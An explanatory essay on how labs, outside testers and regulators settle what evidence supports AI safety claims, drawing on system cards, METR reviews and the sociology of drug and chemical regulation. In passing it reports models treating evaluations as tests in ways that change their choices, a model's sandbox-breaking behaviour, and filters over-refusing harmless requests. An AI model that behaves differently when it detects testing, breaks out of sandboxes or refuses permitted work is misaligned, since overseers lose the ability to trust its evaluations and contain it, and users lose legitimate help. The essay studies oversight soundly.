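# How evidentiary standards for AI safety claims are negotiated between labs and regulators

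## What is an evidentiary standard, and why do claims about AI safety need one?

An evidentiary standard is a set of rules, written or customary, for which evidence counts towards a claim, who may produce it and how much is enough. Courts have such standards, and so do the agencies that license medicines and pesticides. The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called labs, make claims that seem to need one too. When a lab releases a model, it typically states that the model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon or to act dangerously on its own, and it publishes supporting test results. Labs, governments and outside testers are still working out what those results must show, partly through law and partly through custom, while new models arrive every few months.

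On September 1, 2026, the AI lab Anthropic published the system card for a new model, which it offered to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1 and to vetted customers, with looser restrictions, as Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card reports what a new model can do, how the lab tested it and what safeguards the lab applied. In the *System Card* (2026), which runs to more than 200 pages, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty, after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

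This is hard for a reader to check, because the summary attaches no probability to "low" or "very low" and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The difference between the two phrases also doesn't always reflect a change of judgment, as it did in September. In June, it was a clerical error in the system card of the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic corrected that card because the summary gave this same risk as "low" where the detailed section had "very low", according to the change log in Anthropic (2026).

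In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that secrecy makes labs' safety claims hard to check. In most machine learning, they say, researchers share more of their code and data as a claim grows more important, but labs withhold the most when they claim that a model is safe enough. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on outside investigations of AI labs, thinks the problem starts earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the labs' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that talk of auditing them is premature until labs and outsiders produce far more concrete evidence. That is a fair objection to a standard that only checks existing claims, but less of an objection to having a standard at all, since a standard would also include rules about what evidence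 labs must produce.

### The documents and the organisations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so they count the arithmetic operations used in training. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the European Union's threshold for models with "systemic risk" as 10^25 operations and California's as 10^26. A count is easy to apply but would miss a small model with dangerous abilities, so they add a second test based directly on capabilities.

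A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. One of Anthropic's, for example, tests whether a model can plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. The lab decides what to do with the result under its safety framework, its own published policy on which capabilities are dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards they trigger. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

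A safety case requires more than good test results or proof that a lab followed its own framework. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer must explain why its test results are sufficient and show that following its framework keeps the risk acceptable. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules did not make developers think through the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some critics think they create false assurance.

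The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does similar testing. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent group that tests models and reviews the labs' safety evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

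### The parts of a standard

Deciding whether a lab's evidence is enough requires settling six things: what exactly is being claimed, which methods are acceptable, who produces the evidence, what threshold the evidence must meet, who judges it, and what happens if it is inconclusive.

An evidentiary standard starts with the claim being made, because the rest of the standard depends on it. Anyone with the model and the test can repeat a measurement such as "the model scores 58% on a virology test", but "the model is safe enough to release" is a judgment about what such scores mean. Labs can break that judgment into smaller claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic document that covers all the company's models together, bases its August rating for misalignment on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe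 hidden misalignment is very unlikely. This is progress because critics can challenge each claim separately, but the rating still depends on imprecise terms like "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

A numerical threshold can make a safety claim exact but still impossible to check. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the limit of acceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That limit is unambiguous, but measuring the risk directly would take millions of years of operation, so any estimate would have to rest on a chain of assumptions.

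Anthropic's methods include automated tests, trials of how much a model helps people with a task, attempts by experts to extract dangerous assistance, and third-party assessments. These methods change over time. The company no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. The largest factor in its judgment is now its staff's experience of working with the model. Such evidence is open to dispute. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research and found that a survey of how staff used the model was weak evidence, given its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

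Anthropic produced most of the evidence in the September system card, as the card acknowledges. METR assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It had ten business days of access to the model and ran a small number of tests, but its primary evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, all of which Anthropic supplied. Anthropic reported METR's findings as consistent with its own low rating, but METR noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

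Dependence on the producer matters most when the producer has missed something. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons assistance had been off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its verdict from February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Publishing the correction speaks well of the company, but the February verdict had been in circulation for half a year by then.

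Anthropic sets numerical thresholds for some tests. On two long virology tasks it treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies, even the lower level of concern requires success with all ten pathogens, and the model succeeded with one. These results helped Anthropic conclude that the model may cross CB-1. No single score decides whether a model crosses CB-2, the more serious threshold. Anthropic relied instead on weaknesses that testers had observed, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, considered the next model in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed that it had not crossed CB-2, but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered it. Without an answer, even outsiders who agree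 with the lab's conclusion cannot predict the next one.

In a system card, the lab judges its own results against its own policy. Outside reviewers offer a second opinion, but the lab helps set the terms of their review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had far more access and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had seen the evidence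 and could stand behind its conclusions, but its readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

A lab and its outside reviewers can also agree that a model's risk is low but may disagree about whether it has crossed the lab's own warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

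Anthropic handled inconclusive evidence in two ways in the same system card. It could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1, so it treated the model as if it did and applied the matching safeguards. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified this result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to reveal differences between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both decisions may be reasonable, but a written standard would have to specify whether a developer should respond to doubt with caution, as in the first case, or leave the question open, as in the second.

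### Burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who must supply evidence and who loses the decision if that evidence is missing or weak. In a safety case, the developer bears this burden. As Buhl and colleagues describe the method, reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. If a regulator or critic had to demonstrate danger instead, the developer could release the model with the same weak evidence.

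METR's review of the February report shows how the burden of proof can decide whether a safety claim is accepted. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. But it found the company's evidence inadequate to establish that, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone. METR based its agreement on later evidence from other sources, namely its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. If Anthropic had carried the burden of proof before a regulator, a claim that METR believes is true would have failed. This is a real drawback of the rule, but the risk of losing for lack of evidence also gives firms a reason to gather it.

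### Two ways to be wrong

A pass mark can fail in two directions, whoever sets it.

| | The model is safe enough | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Release it** | Correct: people get the benefits | Missed danger: people come to harm |
| **Hold it back** | False alarm: people wait for, or lose, a safe product | Correct: nobody comes to harm |

A stricter pass mark on a safety test produces more false alarms but misses fewer dangers. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given test, reducing one increases the other, and the test itself does not determine where to set the mark.

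People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether to release a model. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is dangerous. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and D the harm from holding back a safe one. Holding back is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, or equivalently when p is greater than D/(D + H). Someone who thinks H is 99 times as large as D should hold the model back once p passes 1%. Someone who thinks H is nine times as large should hold it back only once p passes 10%. If both read the same test results and agree that p is 5%, the first should hold the model back and the second should release it. Neither has made a scientific mistake, because they disagree about the ratio of H to D, which depends on how one weighs benefits to some people against harm to others. Who chooses that ratio, and whether they admit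 to choosing it, is a central concern of sociologists who study regulation.

Anthropic makes this trade-off openly in its cybersecurity filters, which block risky requests to Fable. For Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the filters would refuse some harmless requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the filters on its successor, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic described the safeguards as equally strong. If that is right, Anthropic improved the filters without lowering its safety standard. This is hard for outsiders to tell, because users notice at once when a filter refuses them less often, but a dangerous request that gets through may go unnoticed until somebody acts on the answer.

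A lab can also set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that the company again offers with two levels of safeguards, strict for the public and looser for organisations it has approved for security or biomedical research. This spares some legitimate researchers a false alarm, and it moves part of the evidentiary question from the model to the customer, because the lab must decide what an applicant has to show to be trusted.

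### Why compare AI with medicines and chemicals?

Regulators of medicines and chemicals have for decades had to judge products using evidence from the firms that make them. The firm knows its product best, pays for most of the tests and profits if the product is approved. A drug company runs the clinical trials of its own drug, and a chemical manufacturer commissions the toxicity studies on its own compound. Regulators cannot ignore this evidence, since often nobody else has any, but they cannot simply believe it either. AI labs are in the same position as these firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on labs' claims to letting companies grade their own homework, which has a mixed record in other industries, and notes that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

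The comparison has limits. A medicine stays the same after approval, but labs keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A model, unlike a chemical, may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2 flagged 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior tests as cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior.

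## Who decides what evidence is good enough, according to sociologists of regulation?

Few scholars who have watched regulators at work accept the official account of regulation, in which scientists establish what a drug or chemical does and the regulator then applies the law to their findings. Those who reject it disagree about what should replace it. Most of these scholars based their theories on two American agencies: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution and pesticides.

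### The line between science and policy

Both agencies ask panels of outside scientists to review their evidence. Sheila Jasanoff studied these panels in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) and asked who should define good science when scientific claims are open to negotiation. She called the work they review "regulatory science", meaning research done to support a regulatory decision under deadlines, legal tests and adversarial review. A university toxicologist with a suggestive result can wait for another study, but an agency often has to decide without one and may have to defend its reading of the result in court. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff argues that regulatory science is weak because it must satisfy both scientists and the law, so opponents can attack it on either ground.

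According to *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science*, an earlier article by Jasanoff, opponents usually pick apart an agency's evidence while the agency is writing a rule, and the agency must then put together a plausible scientific case for what it wants to do. Everyone involved also argues about which questions are scientific and which are policy, which Jasanoff calls boundary work. These labels matter because scientists get to answer the scientific questions, while officials or politicians answer the rest.

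One of the book's cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985, the EPA proposed to ban it because animal studies linked it to cancer. The agency's advisory panel judged those studies too flawed to estimate the risk, so the EPA put off the ban and told the manufacturer to run new studies. Alar stayed on apples until 1989, when the manufacturer withdrew it amid a public outcry. The original studies did have flaws, but whether a study is too flawed to act on depends partly on how much risk people who eat apples should bear in the meantime, and toxicologists have no special authority on that question.

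Jasanoff's aim is knowledge that is scientifically acceptable and good enough to support a reasoned decision, without leaving people exposed to a risk while agencies wait for certainty. *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015) restates this aim from her earlier book. She finds a version of it in the American legal rule that agencies need "substantial evidence" for the standards they set. She doesn't conclude that agencies should try to keep policy out of science.

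Jasanoff uses an example from the courts to show that changing who judges the evidence can change who wins. From 1923, American judges admitted scientific evidence if it was generally accepted in its field, but this rule didn't settle which field counted or who spoke for it. In 1993, the Supreme Court made trial judges the gatekeepers and gave them a list of criteria to weigh. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill later found that challenges to expert evidence then ended more often in summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial, and that nearly 90% of those judgments went against plaintiffs. The increase is more informative than the 90% figure, because plaintiffs carry the burden of proof and one would expect most such rulings to go against them anyway.

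On Jasanoff's account, advisers, agencies and firms negotiate the standard, which can become stricter or looser depending on who wins the argument about the boundary between science and policy. The theory is hard to refute because it fits movement in either direction. It would be undermined if scientists wrote criteria in advance and those criteria held no matter who applied them or who stood to lose. A long run of victories for one side would also need an explanation beyond negotiation.

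Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in a 1995 article, *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, that agencies present policy choices as if science had settled them. Toxicologists typically give animals high doses of a chemical, but regulators need to know what low doses do to people. Several curves may fit the animal data equally well yet imply very different risks at low doses, and an experiment large enough to distinguish between them is rarely practical. The agency has to pick a curve, and its choice depends partly on how cautious it wants to be. It then publishes the resulting number as a scientific finding.

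Agencies have good reason to do this, because judges tend to defer to technical expertise, and an official who admits to a value judgment invites a political fight. Courts can add to the pressure. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that the EPA needed adequate reasons to refuse to regulate greenhouse gases, and that if the science was too uncertain to support a judgment, the agency must say so. Jasanoff points out that the ruling depended more on the quality of the agency's justification than on the strength of climate science. An agency's lawyers could reasonably conclude that scientific reasons are the safest to give.

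If Wagner is right about the charade, officials choose the standard of evidence but present their choice as science. Whether they made the standard stricter or looser, outsiders would find it harder to see that anyone had chosen it. The theory would be much weaker if agencies that openly defended their assumptions as policy did no worse in court than agencies that didn't.

### Industry influence

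Many people would say more simply that the industry decides. Marver Bernstein, an American political scientist, developed an early version of this view, now known as capture theory, in 1955. In his account, governments create an agency after a disaster, and it regulates zealously at first. Over time it comes to serve the industry, until another disaster restarts the cycle.

Davis and Abraham (2013), in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation*, use a 1978 manual for regulated companies by Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam to describe how a firm might influence what counts as good evidence. The manual recommends identifying the leading experts in a field and hiring them as consultants or giving them research grants. Owen and Braeutigam add that this takes some finesse, because the experts mustn't realise that they have lost their objectivity. Agencies often want the same experts on their advisory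 panels, so a firm that follows the advice may influence the standard of evidence without approaching the regulator.

The sociologists Courtney Davis and John Abraham think capture theory covers too small a part of government. They propose a theory of corporate bias instead, taking the term from Keith Middlemas, who used it for the privileged access that trade unions had to British Labour governments. In their version, the drug industry gains similar access to ministers and legislators, who then make the agency responsive to the industry. The agency's staff may still be honest and competent. Davis and Abraham also do not assume that the agency began with high ambitions or that the state is passive. A strong government may want to loosen the rules in partnership with industry.

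Davis and Abraham spent eight years studying drug regulation in the United States and the European Union, using mostly documents and about 50 interviews. They describe a series of reforms after 1980 that made regulators increasingly dependent on industry fees, expanded their consultations with firms and shortened approval times. Regulators also asked for less evidence, or different types of evidence, that certain kinds of drugs worked. Governments and companies defended the changes as a way to get innovative medicines to patients sooner.

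Davis and Abraham test that defence by asking whether the resulting decisions were good for patients' health, which they treat as an objective matter of a drug's benefits against its harms. On this view, a patients' group can be mistaken about its members' interests. Some readers will find this high-handed, especially where patients are dying and willing to take risks. But anyone who says a standard has become too lax needs some idea of what it should be, and Davis and Abraham at least state theirs.

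Comparing countries is another way to test the theory. Abraham and Davis's *Drug Safety Regulation in the UK and the US in Changing Political Contexts* reports that between 1971 and 1992 the United States regulated drugs more stringently than the United Kingdom and withdrew fewer for safety reasons. The usual explanation is that the FDA was more distant from the industry and more adversarial towards it than British regulators were. That fits corporate bias well, but withdrawal counts are ambiguous evidence. A country may withdraw fewer drugs because it approves them later and learns from side effects elsewhere, or because it leaves bad drugs on the market. Abraham and Davis think this contrast between the regulators became implausible after 1992 because the political setting changed in both countries.

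The theory of corporate bias predicts that industry and government set the standard together and that it loosens over time. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a series of stricter rules that industry used all its political access to oppose but failed to stop. Carpenter's work on the FDA shows that the agency adopted several such rules before the 1990s.

### What it takes to show capture

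A rule that an industry likes may still be a good rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They define it as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the intent and action of the industry itself. From this definition they derive three things that anyone alleging capture ought to provide:

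1. an account of the public interest that critics could show to be mistaken;
2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most allegations fail on the third condition. The older literature often cites an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views and could be very useful to them. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows what one interested observer expected the commission to do, but not that the commission did it.

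Carpenter and Moss raise a similar objection to the economist Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. Viscusi inferred that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. That may be right, but the rule could also have survived through inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law. Carpenter and Moss also question the proof of what the airline industry intended and did, even though they consider the old federal board that controlled entry to that industry probably the best-documented American case.

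Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high bar will miss some real capture. They also insist that capture comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from having it. Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be fairly common, and the sensible response to it is to repair the regulation.

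The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that statutes could stand in for the public interest, since elected representatives passed them. An analyst could then ask whether an agency had drifted from its statute. But corporate bias often works through the legislature. If an industry obtains a weaker statute and the agency applies it faithfully, an analyst using this measure will find no capture, so it can't be used to decide between the two theories.

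### Reputation and the power to define

Carpenter's own theory, set out in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a long history of the FDA, is that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and also a limit on it. He told Pharmaceutical Executive (*Science and Politics at the FDA*, 2010) that capture can't explain most of this history, because the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the powers the FDA acquired.

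He divides those powers into three kinds. Directive power allows the agency to order a firm to do something, such as meet a manufacturing requirement. Gatekeeping power comes from its veto over new drugs. It shapes decisions that the FDA never sees, since companies abandon promising compounds halfway through testing if they expect the agency to reject them. Conceptual power is the ability to determine the vocabulary and methods that everyone else uses. For example, FDA officials established the three-phase system of clinical trials, and other countries copied it. A firm that designs its research around an agency's concepts has therefore accepted much of the evidentiary standard before it submits any evidence.

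An agency's reputation depends on audiences such as Congress, doctors, patients, firms and the press. The theory predicts that the agency sets the standard and adjusts it to avoid whichever mistake its most important audiences would notice. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, described the pressure against approving drugs in *Drug Kingpin* (2010), a critical review of Carpenter's book. An official who approves a harmful drug may face hearings and lose their career, while one who delays a good drug usually hears nothing about it, because the patients it would have helped don't know who they are. Miller concludes that regulators tend to be too strict.

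Organised patients can reverse this pressure. During the AIDS crisis, activists drew attention to delays in drug approval, and Carpenter has argued that since the 1980s patients have done more than drug companies to make it politically harder to hold a drug back. Some scholars go further and treat patient activism as the main cause of faster approvals. *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era* (Davis and Abraham, 2013) notes that this argument is more common, and apparently more persuasive, in the United States than in Europe, because the American AIDS movement was exceptionally active.

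Scholars even disagree about which way the FDA has moved. Carpenter thinks its power has declined since the 1990s. Miller thinks it has grown, citing larger and longer trials, rising development costs and new powers to restrict drugs after approval. Davis and Abraham find weaker requirements for some kinds of drugs. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator can ask for bigger trials and also accept less convincing results from them. The cost of the evidence is therefore a poor guide to how strict the standard is.

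Several of these theories apply to the FDA's approval of Relenza, an influenza drug, in July 1999. The agency's advisory committee had recommended against approval, and some of its reviewers had doubts. Mulinari and Davis (2020), in *The will of Congress?*, reconstructed the decision from internal reviews, committee transcripts and memos of meetings with the manufacturer. They found that FDA officials had guided the company's analyses and helped build a tenuous argument for approval. The agency also used the drug's label, which summarizes the evidence for doctors, to justify a permissive decision.

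Officials cited a pressing public need for influenza drugs, but Mulinari and Davis found little or no evidence that public health was the main motive, or that patient activists had pushed for the drug. They describe a conflict between the FDA's rigorous scientific culture and its efforts to accommodate Congress and industry. They think the case fits corporate bias theory and parts of the capture and reputation theories. Davis is a leading proponent of corporate bias theory, so her partial support for rival theories deserves some weight.

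However, the Relenza case doesn't settle whether Carpenter's theory or corporate bias is the better explanation. An agency that gave way to Congress to protect its standing would leave much the same memos as one that Congress had steered on the industry's behalf. A case in which Congress and the industry wanted different things would be a better test. People who use Carpenter's theory also need to say in advance which audience matters most. Otherwise they can explain a strict decision by the agency's fear of one audience and a lenient decision by its fear of another. Once they have named the audience, a decision that predictably lost the agency that audience's respect, with nothing gained elsewhere, would be evidence against the theory.

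### Drift that nobody intends

In all the accounts of industry influence described so far, somebody wants the standard to change. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) instead describes how a firm can gain control of a decision simply through the amount of information it supplies. Wagner developed the idea from the EPA's rules on pollution and toxic substances.

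American law requires an agency to consider all the comments it receives on a proposed rule. The agency can't limit comments the way a court limits the length of briefs, and the firms that send them don't pay for the time it takes to read them. A well-funded firm can therefore send technical memos, data and petitions for years, and may sue if the agency overlooks something. Public-interest groups struggle to keep up and to raise money for a dispute that donors can't follow, so many drop out. As a result, most of the record and most of the threats of litigation come from industry. Wagner adds that even staff who believe in the agency's mission may be relieved to let the industry write the rule, since that is the quickest way to finish it.

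Information capture doesn't require weak or corrupt officials, and Wagner argues that it can happen even when the dominant firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone. It may therefore fail Carpenter and Moss's third condition for capture, which requires intent. Rules against officials taking industry jobs would do little to prevent it. Wagner proposes limiting what participants may submit, appointing advocates for interests that nobody represents, and having courts defer more to an agency when all sides have participated vigorously.

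Information capture predicts that the standard will shift in favour of whoever can afford to stay in the process, especially on technical questions that attract little public attention. Researchers could test this by comparing rules on which only industry commented with similar rules on which both sides did. If the agency conceded no more to industry in the first group than in the second, that would count against the theory.

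In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA, which was judging the safety of its own space shuttles, drifted into accepting more risk before it launched Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed to keep hot gas out of a joint. Engineers had designed the joint on the assumption that gas would never damage the seals, but they found damage as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

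On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. Managers asked them for supporting data, and they couldn't supply enough to meet NASA's usual standard for technical arguments. The company's managers then overruled them. In effect, the burden of proof had moved to the people who thought the launch was dangerous. Vaughan argues that almost everyone involved had followed the rules. NASA was under heavy pressure to keep to its schedule, but she found that the pressure shaped what seemed normal, and that managers hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

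If Vaughan is right, the people doing the work will set the real standard, whatever the written one says, and will loosen it in small steps, each reasonable in light of the last. Proof that insiders knew they were breaking the rules would point to ordinary misconduct instead. Her account would also fit poorly with an organisation that regularly tightened its limits after unexpected results. She based the theory on a single disaster, and one can always find a trail of tolerated warnings after a disaster. To know how dangerous such a trail is, one would need to study organisations that tolerated similar warnings and came to no harm.

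### The accounts compared

| Account | Built on | Who sets the standard | Which way it drifts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated boundaries (Jasanoff) | Scientific advisers to the EPA and FDA | Advisers, agencies and firms | Either way | Criteria that hold whoever applies them |
| Science charade (Wagner) | US rules on toxic substances | Agency officials, in the name of science | Either way, and out of sight | Agencies that admit policy choices and fare no worse in court |
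| Corporate bias (Davis and Abraham) | Drug regulation in the US and Europe | Industry together with government | Looser | Stricter rules that industry fought with full political access |
| Reputation (Carpenter) | The FDA | The agency, with an eye to its audiences | Away from the mistake its audiences would notice | Decisions that predictably cost it the respect of its main audience |
| Information capture (Wagner) | EPA rulemaking | Whoever can afford to stay in the process | Towards that party | Similar outcomes whether one side or both took part |
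| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | NASA before the Challenger launch | The people doing the work | Looser, in small steps | Knowing rule-breaking, or anomalies that lead to tighter limits |

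## How did proof for new medicines in the US go from two trials to one?

Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a new medicine works before a company may sell it. The FDA long took this to mean two successful clinical trials. In February 2026, its leaders announced that one would normally be enough. By then, Congress had amended the legal definition only once, in 1997, and the FDA was already approving most new drugs on the basis of a single main trial.

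### Why two trials?

Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA only that a drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object in time. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, used this limited power to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for better safety data. Meanwhile, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked severe limb defects in babies to the drug, which had harmed thousands of them.

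The scandal helped to pass the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to prove that it worked. Thalidomide would probably have met the second requirement, since it was an effective sedative. The idea of requiring proof that drugs work came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had held hearings on expensive drugs of doubtful value before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

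The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. In AMR.Solutions' *FDA Substantial Effectiveness guidance and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper* (2026), John Rex, who develops antifungal drugs, traces the two-trial rule to the plural "investigations". The plural alone is weak support for a rule that could double the cost of a drug's main trials. But the FDA also had a scientific reason to want a second trial, which might expose a result that came from luck or from something peculiar to the first. The words "well-controlled" mattered just as much. Manufacturers had relied on testimonials from doctors, and in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld FDA regulations under which these didn't count.

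### What the second trial adds

Most trials compare patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo or another treatment. Even if the drug does nothing, one group will usually do slightly better by luck. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug has no effect. By convention, a trial succeeds if the drug group does better and the p-value is below 0.05. If the drug does nothing, half of the results below that threshold favour the other group, so the drug passes with probability 0.025, or 1 time in 40.

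An ineffective drug with a 0.025 probability of succeeding in one trial by chance has a probability of 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600, of succeeding in two independent trials, as the statistician Leonhard Held sets out in *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023). A single trial gives the same protection only if its p-value is below 0.00125. This threshold is twice 0.000625 because the usual p-value counts chance results in both directions, for and against the drug.

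Suppose companies test 2,000 drugs, of which 400 work and 1,600 do nothing, and an ordinary trial is large enough to detect a working drug 90% of the time.

| Rule for approval | Useless drugs approved, of 1,600 | Working drugs approved, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary trial, p below 0.05 | 40 | 360 |
| Two ordinary trials, both with p below 0.05 | 1 | 324 |
| One trial twice as large, p below 0.00125 | 1 | about 365 |

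The second trial stops 39 useless drugs but also 36 good ones, since a working drug has to succeed twice too. The large single trial does better on both counts and needs no more patients than the two ordinary ones. So two trials aren't essential, provided that the threshold gets stricter when the number of trials falls. In practice it may not get strict enough. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) represents the FDA's single-trial practice with a threshold of 0.005, which would let through 1 in 400 useless drugs, four times as many as two trials would.

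These figures account only for chance. Two trials can both mislead if they share a flaw, such as a poor measure of whether patients improved. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* notes that, for this reason, the FDA has said two trials with different designs provide more evidence than two identical ones. A single trial lacks this check on its design, even if its p-value is very small.

### The cost of waiting

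Requiring strict proof can also lead to deaths. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and concluded that the law had done patients more harm than good. Critics replied that the number was also falling in other countries and had started to fall before 1962. Their reply weakens Peltzman's estimate, but not the general point that delaying new drugs harms some patients.

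In 1987, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, mainly on the basis of a single trial of 282 patients. The trial's monitors had stopped it early, after 19 patients on the placebo and one on the drug had died. A second trial would have required the FDA to ask more dying people to accept a placebo. In October 1988, activists from the group ACT UP protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

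But not all patients wanted faster approval. By 1994, the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, was asking the FDA not to approve another HIV drug, saquinavir, until a larger trial had tested it. Its members had seen several drugs approved early and still didn't know how well those drugs worked.

The FDA's main concession, in 1992, was accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement (often a laboratory result) that researchers expect to predict the outcomes patients care about. With HIV, for example, a company could show that a drug raised the number of certain immune cells without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. The company then had to confirm the benefit in a later trial while the drug was on sale.

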